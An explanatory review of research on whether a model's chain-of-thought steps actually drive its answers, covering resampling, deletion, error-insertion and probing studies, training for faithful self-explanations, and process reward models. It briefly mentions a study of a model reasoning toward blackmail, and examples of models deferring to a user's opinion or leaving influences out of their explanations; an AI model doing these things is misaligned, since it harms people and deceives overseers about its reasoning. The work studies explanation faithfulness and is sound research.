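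Some decorative steps were self-checks. In one chain, the model simplified an expression to cot x and then reworked it as a check. Corrupting the numbers in the check changed the model's confidence by less than a hundred-billionth. We should expect so small a change even from a genuine check that finds no error, since a model that is already certain cannot become more certain. A better test is whether the check helps when an earlier step is wrong. Zhao and colleagues corrupted the earlier steps but left a correct self-check in place, and in some cases the model still gave the wrong answer. By adjusting the model's internal activity as it processed such checks, they got it to recover the right answer in at best about half of these cases.

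The scores do carry information about groups of steps. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains, the model kept most of its accuracy, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on the shortened chains. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its chains shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. (The abstract gives a 66% reduction, which seems to be the share that remained.) *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also looks for a small set of steps that is enough to produce the answer.

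The weakness of this method is that it forces an answer, so a sentence that matters because of the reasoning it leads to will score low. This is why the older method missed the turning point in the binary problem. Some of the steps that Zhao and colleagues label decorative could matter in the same way.

### Measuring within one fixed chain

Two other methods avoid generating any new text. The first, also from *Thought Anchors*, uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one. It blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the predictions for each later sentence change. This detects direct links between sentences, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. The two measures agreed only modestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart (1 would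 be perfect agreement). Some of the measured change may come from the disruption itself, because hiding part of a model's own text creates conditions that did not occur in its training.

The second method is AttriCoT, which Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It deletes one sentence, keeps the rest of the chain exactly as written, and computes how probable the model finds each later sentence:

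influence of i on t = (average log-probability of sentence t with i present) − (the same with i deleted)

The general method fits a linear model to many such deletions, but with single deletions the result is simply this difference. If the sentence "so the number is 419,430" makes a later step using 419,430 far more probable, it gets a high score for that step. The score applies only to this chain. If the sentence had been missing from the start, the model might have written something else and still reached 19.

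Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four models and five datasets. They deleted the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. On grade-school word problems, AttriCoT did 3% to 19% better than the best version of the masking method from *Thought Anchors*, and it also did better almost everywhere else. But this drop in probability is nearly the same quantity that AttriCoT calculates, so its lead is expected. The comparison does not show which method better finds the steps behind the final answer.

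As with argument maps, single deletions can miss a step that the chain repeats. If a chain states a number twice, deleting either mention may have little effect on the answer. AttriCoT's results improved only slightly when it also deleted sentences two at a time, though it tried only a random sample of pairs.

### Putting errors in

An experimenter can put an error in a step instead of removing it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), removal tests whether the model needs its chain of thought, while an inserted error tests whether the chain constrains what the model writes next.

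In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening of a correct solution to a grade-school problem, with one calculation falsified, and let them finish. They used 100 problems for each kind of corruption. Average accuracy fell from 96% to 78%, but the drop varied widely between models. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%, while GPT-5.2 lost 7 points, Qwen3 235B lost 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost none.

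In one problem, the falsified line was 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini continued from it, halving 54 and answering 27 instead of 28. In another, the line for Carmen's money was 40 − 7 = 89 dollars. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, recalculated the amount as 33, and got the right total. Mistral Large said it would correct any mistakes and also recalculated, but it never pointed out which line was wrong.

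Those solutions came from the dataset, but in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted the models' own reasoning. They tested nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters, starting from correct chains of thought for 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve, plus smaller sets in science and logic. At five points in each chain, they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inserting a false fact or pasting in a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued the chain eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust on a problem if at least five runs ended with the correct answer.

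Most models recovered from changes to their reasoning almost every time. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The two strongest still recovered more than 99% of the time after five wrong steps with reasoning in between. Models often recovered by expressing doubt, typically in a sentence starting with "Wait". Sentences expressing doubt made up about 15% of ordinary text and became much more common right after a change. Paraphrasing was the most consistently harmful change, though it was meant to be harmless. Another model reworded the chain so far, keeping its meaning but removing most of the doubt. The models then continued in the more confident style and made more mistakes.

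Models reason at greater length when they recover from an error. A single wrong step made the rest of the chain 9% to 32% longer for eight of the nine models, and almost five times as long for the ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

All the models could already solve every problem, so these results are weaker evidence about repair on problems near the limit of a model's ability. A model may also reject inserted text more easily than its own mistakes. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand or taken from other chains had almost no effect on the outcome, while sentences the model produced at that point sometimes stopped the blackmail altogether. This contrast did not fully hold in mathematics, where handwritten sentences were more likely than the model's own to provoke some immediate reaction.

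### Why the measurements disagree

The table compares the methods, with costs for checking every sentence of a 144-sentence chain.

| Method | What changes | What it measures | Approximate cost | What can hide an important step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling (Bogdan and colleagues) | The model writes something different at that point | Shift in final answers | 14,400 continuations | The content returns later |
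| Altered numbers and a forced answer (Zhao and colleagues) | Numbers in the step, with and without earlier changes | Confidence in the original answer | 580 short readings | The step works through later reasoning |
| Deletion, then continuation (Aravindan and Kejriwal) | Steps go missing | Accuracy of the final answer | 144 continuations or more | The model fills the gap |
| Corruption, then continuation (von Recum and colleagues) | A step becomes wrong | Whether most runs still end correctly | 1,150 continuations per type of error | The model repairs the error |
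| Attention suppression (Bogdan and colleagues) | Later text cannot draw on the sentence | Shift in later predictions | 144 passes through the chain | The influence is indirect |
| AttriCoT (Wei and colleagues) | The sentence goes; the rest stays fixed | Probability of the later text | 144 passes, plus one per sentence of the question | The chain repeats the content |

Resampling takes far more compute than the other methods in the table. If the continuations average half the length of the original chains, analyzing one chain takes about 30 million tokens.

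Deleting steps and corrupting them can give opposite results for the same model. When Aravindan and Kejriwal left out some of the steps, Gemma 3 4B still got 91% of problems right, the same as before. A false calculation lowered its accuracy by 56 points. The two tests used different samples of problems, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The model could evidently fill in a missing step but tended to rely on a wrong one.

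The methods also place the important steps in different parts of the chain. Von Recum and colleagues found that early disruptions did more damage, while Zhao and colleagues found higher scores, on average, for later steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which corrupting a step stopped having any effect about 70–85% of the way through the chain. The position of the answer in the text may partly explain these differences. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models given a conflicting answer in the chain followed it over their own correct calculation. If a late step contains the answer, changing that step can change the result even if its reasoning had no effect.

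Repair is the most serious complication, because it makes important steps look unimportant. In a corruption test,

measured effect ≈ P(the model fails to repair the error) × P(the answer changes, if the error stands)

Suppose an error always ruins the answer unless the model repairs it. A model that repairs it 95% of the time changes its answer in 5% of runs, and one that repairs it 40% of the time changes its answer in 60%, even though the step and its place in the argument are the same. Von Recum and colleagues came close to showing this directly by switching models after a disruption 30% of the way through a chain. Robustness depended almost entirely on which model continued the chain. The strong QwQ-32B was robust on 97% of problems when it continued the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chains. The small model was robust on 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's chains, about the same as on its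 own.

A step can therefore score near zero either because nothing depends on it or because the model corrects it. A model may ignore a false remark about the café in Anna's argument because it doesn't affect the conclusion, while a good model will recalculate a falsified version of Carmen's 33 dollars because the total depends on it. Expressions of doubt and extra length in the continuation can help to distinguish the two cases, though some models correct an error without comment. Resilience should also help, because a model would keep restating Carmen's 33 dollars after repeated cuts but probably not the remark about the café.

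## Can a model say which step its answer depends on?

The experiments described so far take from a hundred to many thousands of model runs for a single chain of thought. Asking the model which step its answer depended on would take far less computation, but it only helps if the model has information about which steps matter and can report it. The evidence that models have this information is much stronger than the evidence that they can report it.

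### The smallest set of steps that still works

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for information about which steps their answers depend on. They used five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters and two collections of hard mathematics problems, HARP and MATH-500. They counted a step as important if removing it stopped the model from reaching the correct answer. Removing a single step often has no measurable effect, so they looked for a small group of steps that was enough for the model to reach the correct answer without the rest.

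A group has to pass two tests. The first is sufficiency. The model receives the question followed by only these steps and the words "So the answer is", and completes the sentence five times:

sufficiency = number of correct completions / 5

The sentence "the answer is 19" would pass this test by itself. The second test, attainability, rules it out by asking how naturally the steps follow from the question. It uses perplexity (PPL), a measure of how surprising a model finds a text, with lower values for more predictable text:

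attainability = 1 − [PPL(steps) − PPL(full chain)] / [PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full chain)]

The attainability score is 1 if the selected steps are as predictable as the full chain and 0 if they are only as predictable as the answer with no reasoning. Suppose the full chain has a perplexity of 2, the bare answer 12, and the selected steps 4. Their attainability is 1 − (4 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 0.8, which just meets the minimum required for both scores.

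The team kept only chains that reached the correct answer on problems the model usually got wrong without reasoning. They deleted sentences that revealed the answer and cut each chain at the first point where the model had written enough to answer. On HARP, this point came on average between a third and two thirds of the way through the chain, depending on the model. Only 114 to 235 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 passed all the filters.

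Even 50 steps have more than a quadrillion possible subsets, so the search for the smallest one has to take shortcuts.

1. Estimate how strongly each step influences each later step. The estimate comes from the model's gradients, which show how much the probability of the later text would shift if the model's numerical representation of the earlier step changed slightly.
2. Work backward from the last step, keeping the steps that influence it directly or through other steps. Discard the rest.
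3. Delete the remaining step with the least average influence and test the group again. If either score falls below 0.8, put the step back.
4. Continue until every further deletion fails.

For comparison, the team also ran the search with the steps in random order, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, reading the chain and choosing which steps to discard and in what order to try the others. On average across all models and datasets, the gradient method cut the chains to 25% of their steps, random order to 28%, and Gemini's ranking to 37%. The gradient method produced shorter chains than random order in nine of ten comparisons, usually by a few percentage points, while Gemini's ranking produced longer chains than random order in all ten.

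A quarter of the steps is still a lot, and the search rarely isolates one step on which the answer depends. For GPT-OSS-20B on HARP, it keeps about 14 sentences from a chain of 97. The conclusion also doesn't always depend on the steps that Nikankin and colleagues call important, because the order of deletion can change which steps the search keeps. In the version of Anna's argument where a friend takes the same train every day, a search that deletes the friend first has to keep the train's arrival time, and one that deletes the arrival time first has to keep the friend. The step that remains is labeled "important", though the conclusion would survive removing either one alone.

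### What a probe can read and a judge cannot

A model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from them. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. They counted a step as important if it was in the final group, and as removable if the search discarded it at the outset for having too little influence. They left out the steps that the search later deleted one at a time. The probes were right 80% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

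The probes' accuracy fell to between 57% and 76% when a model processed a step without the question or the earlier reasoning. The probes did not need the later steps, because a model's activations at one step can't depend on text it has not yet written. So a model has information about whether a step will matter before it writes the steps that use it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse at labeling single steps. Even given the question and the whole chain, it was right at most 60% of the time. The paper concludes that reading the text alone is probably not enough to identify important steps, and that researchers should look inside the model.

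But the comparison was uneven. The probes had learned from thousands of labeled steps, while Gemini received no examples. Gemini's instructions also described a removable sentence as one that could be deleted while leaving all later sentences logically supported, which is a test of logical dependence. The labels record whether the model can still reach the answer, which is closer to causal dependence. The two can differ because a model can often fill in a missing calculation. In the published examples, an integral set up to find an area is labeled "removable" and "Let's compute vectors" is labeled "important", so a careful reader following Gemini's instructions could get both wrong.

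Another result from the same study suggests that the text does contain the information, so it isn't private to the model that wrote it. The team had one model read chains written by another and trained probes on the reader's activations. These predicted which steps mattered to the writer about as well as probes trained on the writer's own activations. Models still lack a way to turn those activations into a reliable statement in words.

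The study does not show whether a model can say which step its own answer depends on, because Gemini judged chains that other models had written, and the five models were not asked to rank their own steps.

There is also a risk of circularity, because the probes predicted labels from the model's activations, and those labels came from a search guided by gradients, which are also computed inside the model. To check, Nikankin and colleagues trained new probes on labels from the random-order search, which uses no gradients. Accuracy was 75% to 83%, almost as high as before, compared with 50% when they assigned the labels at random. The probes must therefore be detecting something about whether the model can do without a step. The reported accuracy may be slightly too high, since the team used each probe's best result during training and seems to have divided individual steps, not whole chains,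 between training and testing.

What makes a step important by this measure is less clear. Position, length, the amount of arithmetic and phrases such as "let me check" were only weakly related to the probes' results, and an attempt to sort the important steps by function was inconclusive. Bogdan and colleagues had found a clearer pattern using resampling, with planning sentences mattering most. The results may differ because the sufficiency test forces an immediate answer, as did the older method that gave plans low scores.

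### Noticing that the reasoning has changed

A model with special access to its own reasoning should notice when someone has tampered with that reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested recent reasoning models both during reasoning and afterward. The models detected changes with very modest accuracy and had trouble identifying the kind of change. They did about as well on other models' chains of thought as on their own.

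A model could be bad at spotting edits but good at knowing what its answer depends on, or the reverse. Still, here, as with the probes, having written the chain itself did not help the model much.

### The smallest change that would alter the answer

Models can also explain a decision by describing what would have changed it, which is called a self-generated counterfactual explanation. For example, a model that predicts heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 might add that it would have predicted no disease at 110. If the prediction actually switches at 125, this explanation is true but makes the decision look much less sensitive to blood pressure than it is. An explanation that gave 130 instead would be closer to the switching point but false, because the model would still predict disease at 130.

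Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such explanations on three prediction tasks:

- whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, given their age and education
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors
- whether a patient has heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol

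Each dataset contained every combination of a limited set of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases, so the researchers could record a model's prediction for every case and find exactly where it changed. They then asked the model to revise a case so that it would have made the opposite prediction, and gave the model the revised case in a new conversation.

The seven models, from 2024 and early 2025, almost always found a change that worked, but they changed much more than they needed to. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks. The researchers measured the size of a change by expressing the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range, then averaging the fractions. On average, o3's changes exceeded the smallest successful change by 0.16 on incomes, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When o3 had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest house in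 the dataset 46% of the time. Across all models and tasks, 2.9% of revisions were the smallest that would have worked.

When explicitly asked for the smallest change, the models made the opposite error and changed too little, so most revisions left the prediction as it was. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. The share of exact answers rose to 14.9%, but no model got above 32% on any task. More capable models did no better overall, and neither did models that reasoned at length before answering.

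The failures most likely occur because models predict their own behavior poorly. Unstable predictions don't explain them. When Mayne and colleagues rephrased the income question 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its unsuccessful revisions failed under every phrasing. They also report that models can calculate the distance measure reliably, so miscalculation is probably not the cause either.

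The steps an answer depends on have margins too, such as Anna's 25 spare minutes. A model could calculate those margins from the written steps. The income and heart disease tasks had no written rule to consult, so models may well do better at finding the margin in an explicit argument than they did on those tasks. But their statements about what would have changed a judgment need testing.

### Teaching models which words mattered

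If models describe their own decisions badly, training might help. But correct descriptions to train on are hard to find, because people don't know what drove a model's answer either. Four research groups instead ran an experiment on the model first and used the result as the training signal.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used the simplest experiment. They hid one word of a text at a time and measured how much less confident the model became in its original classification:

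influence of a word = P(original answer, with the word) − P(original answer, with the word hidden)

If hiding "hate" in "I hate waking up early" lowers the probability of "negative" more than hiding any other word, the model learns to name "hate" as the most important word. The researchers also trained the model to give two other kinds of explanation. In one, it repeats the sentence with the important word blanked out. In the other, it replaces that word with one that should change the classification, such as "love".

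Researchers trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to explain how they judged the sentiment of tweets, the topic of news headlines, and whether one sentence follows from another. An explanation passed the test if editing the text as it indicated changed the model's answer in a separate session. For the larger model on tweets, training raised the pass rate from 14% to 26% for explanations that named a word, from 11% to 20% for those that blanked one out, and from 30% to 60% for those that replaced one. The pass rate rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and explanation style.

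The pass rates for naming and blanking out words look low partly because the training examples passed only about a third of the time. Hiding one word is often not enough. In "I hate this awful rain", for example, the model can still recognize the mood from "awful" when "hate" is hidden.

Training in one explanation style usually helped with the others, so the models had learned more than a format. The training helped less on new tasks. A model that had learned to name important words in tweets improved by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on news headlines. Models trained in the other two styles struggled to explain their answers on unfamiliar tasks.

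### Predicting the result of an experiment

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can learn about itself better than other models can. In the most relevant test, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded Qwen3-8B's answers with and without it. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

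The trained copy of Qwen got both parts right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same data about Qwen, and 9% for the untrained Qwen. The untrained Qwen predicted a change less than 9% of the time, although the hint made a difference in roughly half the cases.

The other two tests concerned the model's internals. In one, the researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations with those from a different sentence, such as one about Rome instead of Paris, and trained models to predict the effect on Qwen's answer. Qwen predicted 64% of the effects exactly, and Llama 54%. In the other, models learned to describe what kind of text sets off a particular pattern of activations in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B's own descriptions scored 76 out of 100, compared with 70 for Qwen's. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, or 74 after extra training to match up the two Llama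 models' activations.

The models in these results described themselves only in a loose sense. Llama-3-8B described the patterns of its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. Li and colleagues suggest that having similar activations is what helps. They also trained only a copy of the model and left the original unchanged, so the trained copy was describing the original rather than itself as it was after training.

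The advantage on hints appears to conflict with the finding that one model's probes can identify the important steps in another's chain. The advantage may depend on what the model has to predict. How easily "Hint: A" sways an answer is particular to each model, whereas the steps needed to solve a math problem depend largely on the problem.

The models' ability to describe activation patterns carried over to kinds of activation that did not appear in training. But the models were trained on each of the three tests separately, and the hint questions all had the same form. The experiment gives no evidence that learning to predict the effect of a hint helps a model predict the effect of other kinds of influence.

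### Rewarding explanations for admitting an influence

A model may be able to detect an influence on its answer and still leave it out of its explanation. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted phrase had changed their answer. The models became considerably better at detecting this, but they still tended to leave the phrase out when they explained their answers in their own words.

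The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the explanations themselves. They added either a random word or someone's opinion to a question. In one example, "Jordan stayed late at the office" becomes "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office". If the model now gives a different reason for Jordan's behavior, its explanation should mention "secretly". If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The reward is

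1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and the insertion changed the answer, or if neither is true; otherwise 0.

The test measures how closely a model's mentions of the insertion correlate with changes in its answer across a dataset. A score of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. For example, a model that mentions the insertion in 80% of the cases where the insertion changed its answer and 15% of the cases where it didn't would score about 0.65.

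With inserted opinions, the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.66 for Llama and from 0.06 to 0.61 for Qwen. With random words, it rose from 0.05 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.21 to 0.40 for Qwen. On two new datasets, Qwen still scored 0.69 with opinions, but Llama fell to 0.25. The improvement with random words hardly transferred to these datasets, where both models scored below 0.1.

Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was also poor. In the table of results, the best score was 0.18, for a Llama model trained on opinions and tested on random words. The paper's discussion instead attributes this score to a model trained on random words and tested on opinions, and treats it as a hint that the model had learned an abstract rule about disclosure. The model trained on random words scored only 0.06 on opinions, compared with 0.04 before training, so there is little support for an abstract rule.

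The gains may also be partly an artifact. Before training, Cheah and colleagues labeled which insertions changed the model's answer, and they did not update those labels as the model changed. They point out that the model's answers may have shifted toward the old labels, which would raise the score without making the explanations more honest.

### Training the chain of thought to be predictive

In the studies so far, the explanation came after the answer or replaced it. Hase and Potts (2026) trained the chain of thought itself in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They reason that a reader of a faithful chain should be able to predict how the model would answer a slightly different question.

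1. Add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors one of the answers, and let the model reason and answer.
2. Let the model answer the same question without the cue.
3. Show the first chain of thought and answer to a second model, the simulator, and have it guess the answer from step 2.
4. If the guess is wrong, have an untrained copy of the first model rewrite the chain to state the cue's role, up to ten times, until the simulator guesses correctly.
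5. Train the model to write chains that lead to correct guesses and to avoid those that don't.

The model may still defer to the professor, as long as its reasoning makes that clear. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which the user's husband had been saving, and says they think the answer is no. Before training, the model agreed and gave reasons that didn't mention the user's opinion. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

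Hase and Potts scored the simulator with the G-mean, the square root of the share of influenced answers it catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identifies. A simulator that caught a quarter of the influenced answers and raised no false alarms would score 50%. Training raised the G-mean for the open model gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of these, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The simulator's guesses from the answer alone hardly improved, so the chain must have become more informative.

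Simply telling a model how the test worked also helped. Qwen3-235B improved by about 11 points this way, compared with 36 from training, so it evidently had some of the ability already.

Training transferred better than in the other studies, but not equally to all cues. A smaller model trained on general knowledge questions improved by 28 to 47 points on science, ethics and medical questions it had not trained on. Models also learned to admit the influence of new kinds of cue that favored an answer, but hardly learned to do so for cues that counted against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Even after training on such cues, Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53% to 57%.

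The method did little for ordinary changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points at best, and on two of the datasets it rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because its reasoning was more informative. Training on cues did not help with these ordinary changes, and training on ordinary changes did not help with cues.

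A further experiment suggests this is because a model can't explain the influence that matters when it doesn't know which cue it will be tested on. Hase and Potts removed the cue from the question the model was reasoning about and put it in the second question instead. To help the simulator, the model now had to say in advance how it would react to a cue it had not seen. It learned to guess, and might discuss a comment in an answer key when the second question mentioned a professor.

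### From parts of the question to steps of the reasoning

None of these four methods trains a model to name a load-bearing step in its own reasoning. Their training signals come from experiments that change something in the question or, in two of the tests by Li and colleagues, concern the model's activations. A tweet's most important word and a professor's opinion, for example, are influential parts of the input, not steps the model wrote on the way to its answer.

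Hase and Potts came closest, because their training sometimes produces a sentence in the chain of reasoning that the answer seems to depend on. If the model writes that it will adjust its response to match the user's view, the rest of its argument for "no" depends on that sentence. But the training only tests what happens when the user's opinion is removed from the question, and never removes or alters the sentence itself. The opinion could therefore affect the answer directly, while the sentence correctly reports that influence but has no effect on the answer.

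To train a model to name the steps its answers depend on, researchers would need to have those steps labeled in many chains. Doi and colleagues considered identifying them inherently difficult, since each step has to influence later steps as well as the final answer. Resampling every sentence takes too much compute to do for thousands of chains. The search by Nikankin and colleagues takes much less, and they have already used it to label steps in nearly 7,000 chains. They suggest training models on the important steps alone, which should teach them to write shorter chains. Nobody in these studies has used the labels to train a model to say which steps it needed.

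A model trained this way would write different chains as it learned, so its labels would go out of date even faster than those for inserted words. Freezing the original model and training a copy to comment on it, as Li and colleagues did, would avoid the problem. A different model might also be able to comment, given how well probes worked on other models' chains. The commenting model would still need testing on unfamiliar kinds of problem, where most of the training methods here lost much of their effect. It would also have learned only which steps matter, which is a separate skill from locating errors.

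## How do process reward models judge each step?

A process reward model is a verifier trained to locate errors by scoring every step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model gives the whole solution a single score. Both usually start as ordinary language models. To build a process reward model, developers either replace the final layer with one that outputs a number after each step, or train the model to produce a token for "correct" or "incorrect" after each step and use the probability of "correct" as the score. Many newer process reward models write a short analysis of a step before judging it.

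Training requires many solutions whose steps already carry labels, 1 for good and 0 for bad. For a step with label y and score r, training reduces

loss = −[ y × ln r + (1 − y) × ln(1 − r) ]

If the label is 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The verifier therefore learns to predict whatever the labels record, so the labeling method matters a great deal.

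Developers use the scores mainly to choose between solutions and to train other models. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to the same problem and the verifier picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the scores become the reward.

### Labels from human readers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared process and outcome reward models on grade-school problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step contained a false statement, or if it had to be undone to reach the correct solution. Steps before the marked one were labelled "correct", and the marked step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. Each label applies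 to all the reasoning up to that step, so a faultless line of algebra is still labelled incorrect if it comes after a major mistake.

The team then had a model write 96 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing an answer. Majority voting got 22.3% of problems wrong, the outcome reward model 14.8%, and the process reward model 14.1%. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 11.4% had at least one wrong step under majority voting, compared with 4.4% with the outcome model and 3.5% with the process model. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is too small to mean much, because the 3.5% could be anything from 0.5% to 6.5% depending on how disagreements between raters are counted. Surprisingly, the outcome model's scores agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to their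 dataset.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues published *Let's Verify Step by Step* and released PRM800K, which contains 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to MATH competition problems. On these harder problems, training on step labels clearly beat training on final answers, and their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test set. The result probably differs from the one on grade-school problems because those take only a few steps, so scoring the whole solution loses little information.

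Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first mistake. The labels therefore don't show whether a later step corrected the mistake, and this gap matters for finding decisive errors.

### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the readers with a second model, called the completer. It defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, the completer receives the solution up to and including that step and finishes it eight times:

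soft label = number of correct answers / 8

hard label = 1 if at least one answer is correct, otherwise 0

The team labeled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained a verifier on the hard labels. A DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters wrote 256 solutions to each MATH problem, and the verifier picked a correct one for 47.0% of the problems. Majority voting was right on 45.4%, and an outcome reward model on 45.3%.

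The soft label is nearly the same quantity that researchers measure when they resample a chain of thought. It estimates the chance of a right answer once the step is in place, and the change from one step's label to the next estimates the second step's advantage. The label doesn't measure whether the step is correct. In the example about binary digits, the decision to convert to decimal would get a label of about 0.75, although such a decision is neither true nor false.

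A step's prospects can differ from its correctness. A wrong step can get a good label if the completer repairs it, and a correct step can get a bad one if the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. Hard labels, which mark a step good if at least one continuation succeeds, make good labels for wrong steps much more common. If only 30% of continuations from a wrong step succeed, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight will. If a weak completer succeeds from a correct step one time in ten, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time, and the step will be labeled bad.

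Solutions that reach the right answer often contain wrong steps. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions that ended in the correct answer. The experts found errors in 3.5% of these solutions on grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested four small open models on grade-school and mid-level MATH problems that they sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Of the 2,052 solutions that reached the right answer, 231 (11%) contained an error.

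Labels based on prospects can help identify the steps a conclusion depends on, because a harmless error, such as a wrong guess about Anna's café, keeps a high label even though a careful reader would mark it wrong. But an important error also keeps a high label if the completer corrects it, which is the same problem that repair causes in the corruption tests.

A verifier trained on correctness can identify the weakest step, but its score doesn't indicate whether the conclusion depends on that step.

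### Noisy labels and better ones

Even as a measure of prospects, a few continuations give a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is 50%, anything from 4 to 12 successes in 16 attempts would be unremarkable, so the same step could get a label of 0.25 or 0.75. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a verifier called BetaPRM to predict how far its own score can be trusted. For each step it outputs the estimated chance of success, μ, and a concentration, κ, which is higher when the estimate is more reliable. The uncertainty of the score is

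σ = √[ μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) ]

Two steps can both score 0.8, one with κ = 3 and an uncertainty of 0.20, the other with κ = 99 and an uncertainty of 0.04. Penalizing solutions with many uncertain steps improved best-of-16 selection by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the verifier's base model. Using the uncertainties to decide when to stop generating solutions and which step to restart from saved up to a third of the tokens and slightly raised accuracy. But BetaPRM estimates how reliable a forecast of success is, so a wrong step that the completer nearly always repairs could get a high score with high reliability.

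A model can label the correctness of steps directly, without human readers, by checking each step many times. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) ran 16 independent checks of every solution and took a majority vote on each step. These votes agreed with the researchers' own judgments on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A verifier trained on the votes also did slightly better than one trained on checks by a model that had seen the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that a checker that knows the answer tends to accept flawed steps when the solution ends correctly and reject sound ones when it doesn't.

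### From step scores to a solution score

To choose between solutions, a program has to combine each solution's step scores into one number, and different rules for combining them can choose different solutions. Suppose one solution has five steps that each score 0.9, and another has four steps that score 1.0 and one that scores 0.6. Multiplying the scores gives about 0.59 for the first and 0.60 for the second, so that rule chooses the second. Taking the lowest score gives 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so that rule chooses the first.

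| Rule | Even solution | Uneven solution | Which wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.59 | 0.60 | Uneven, narrowly |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.60 | Even |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.92 | Uneven |
| Sum | 4.5 | 4.6 | Uneven |
| Last step | 0.90 | 1.00, or 0.60 if the weak step is last | Depends on the order |

To combine step scores into one score for a solution, *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies them, *Math-Shepherd* takes the lowest, and BetaPRM starts from their average. Summing them is standard in reinforcement learning.

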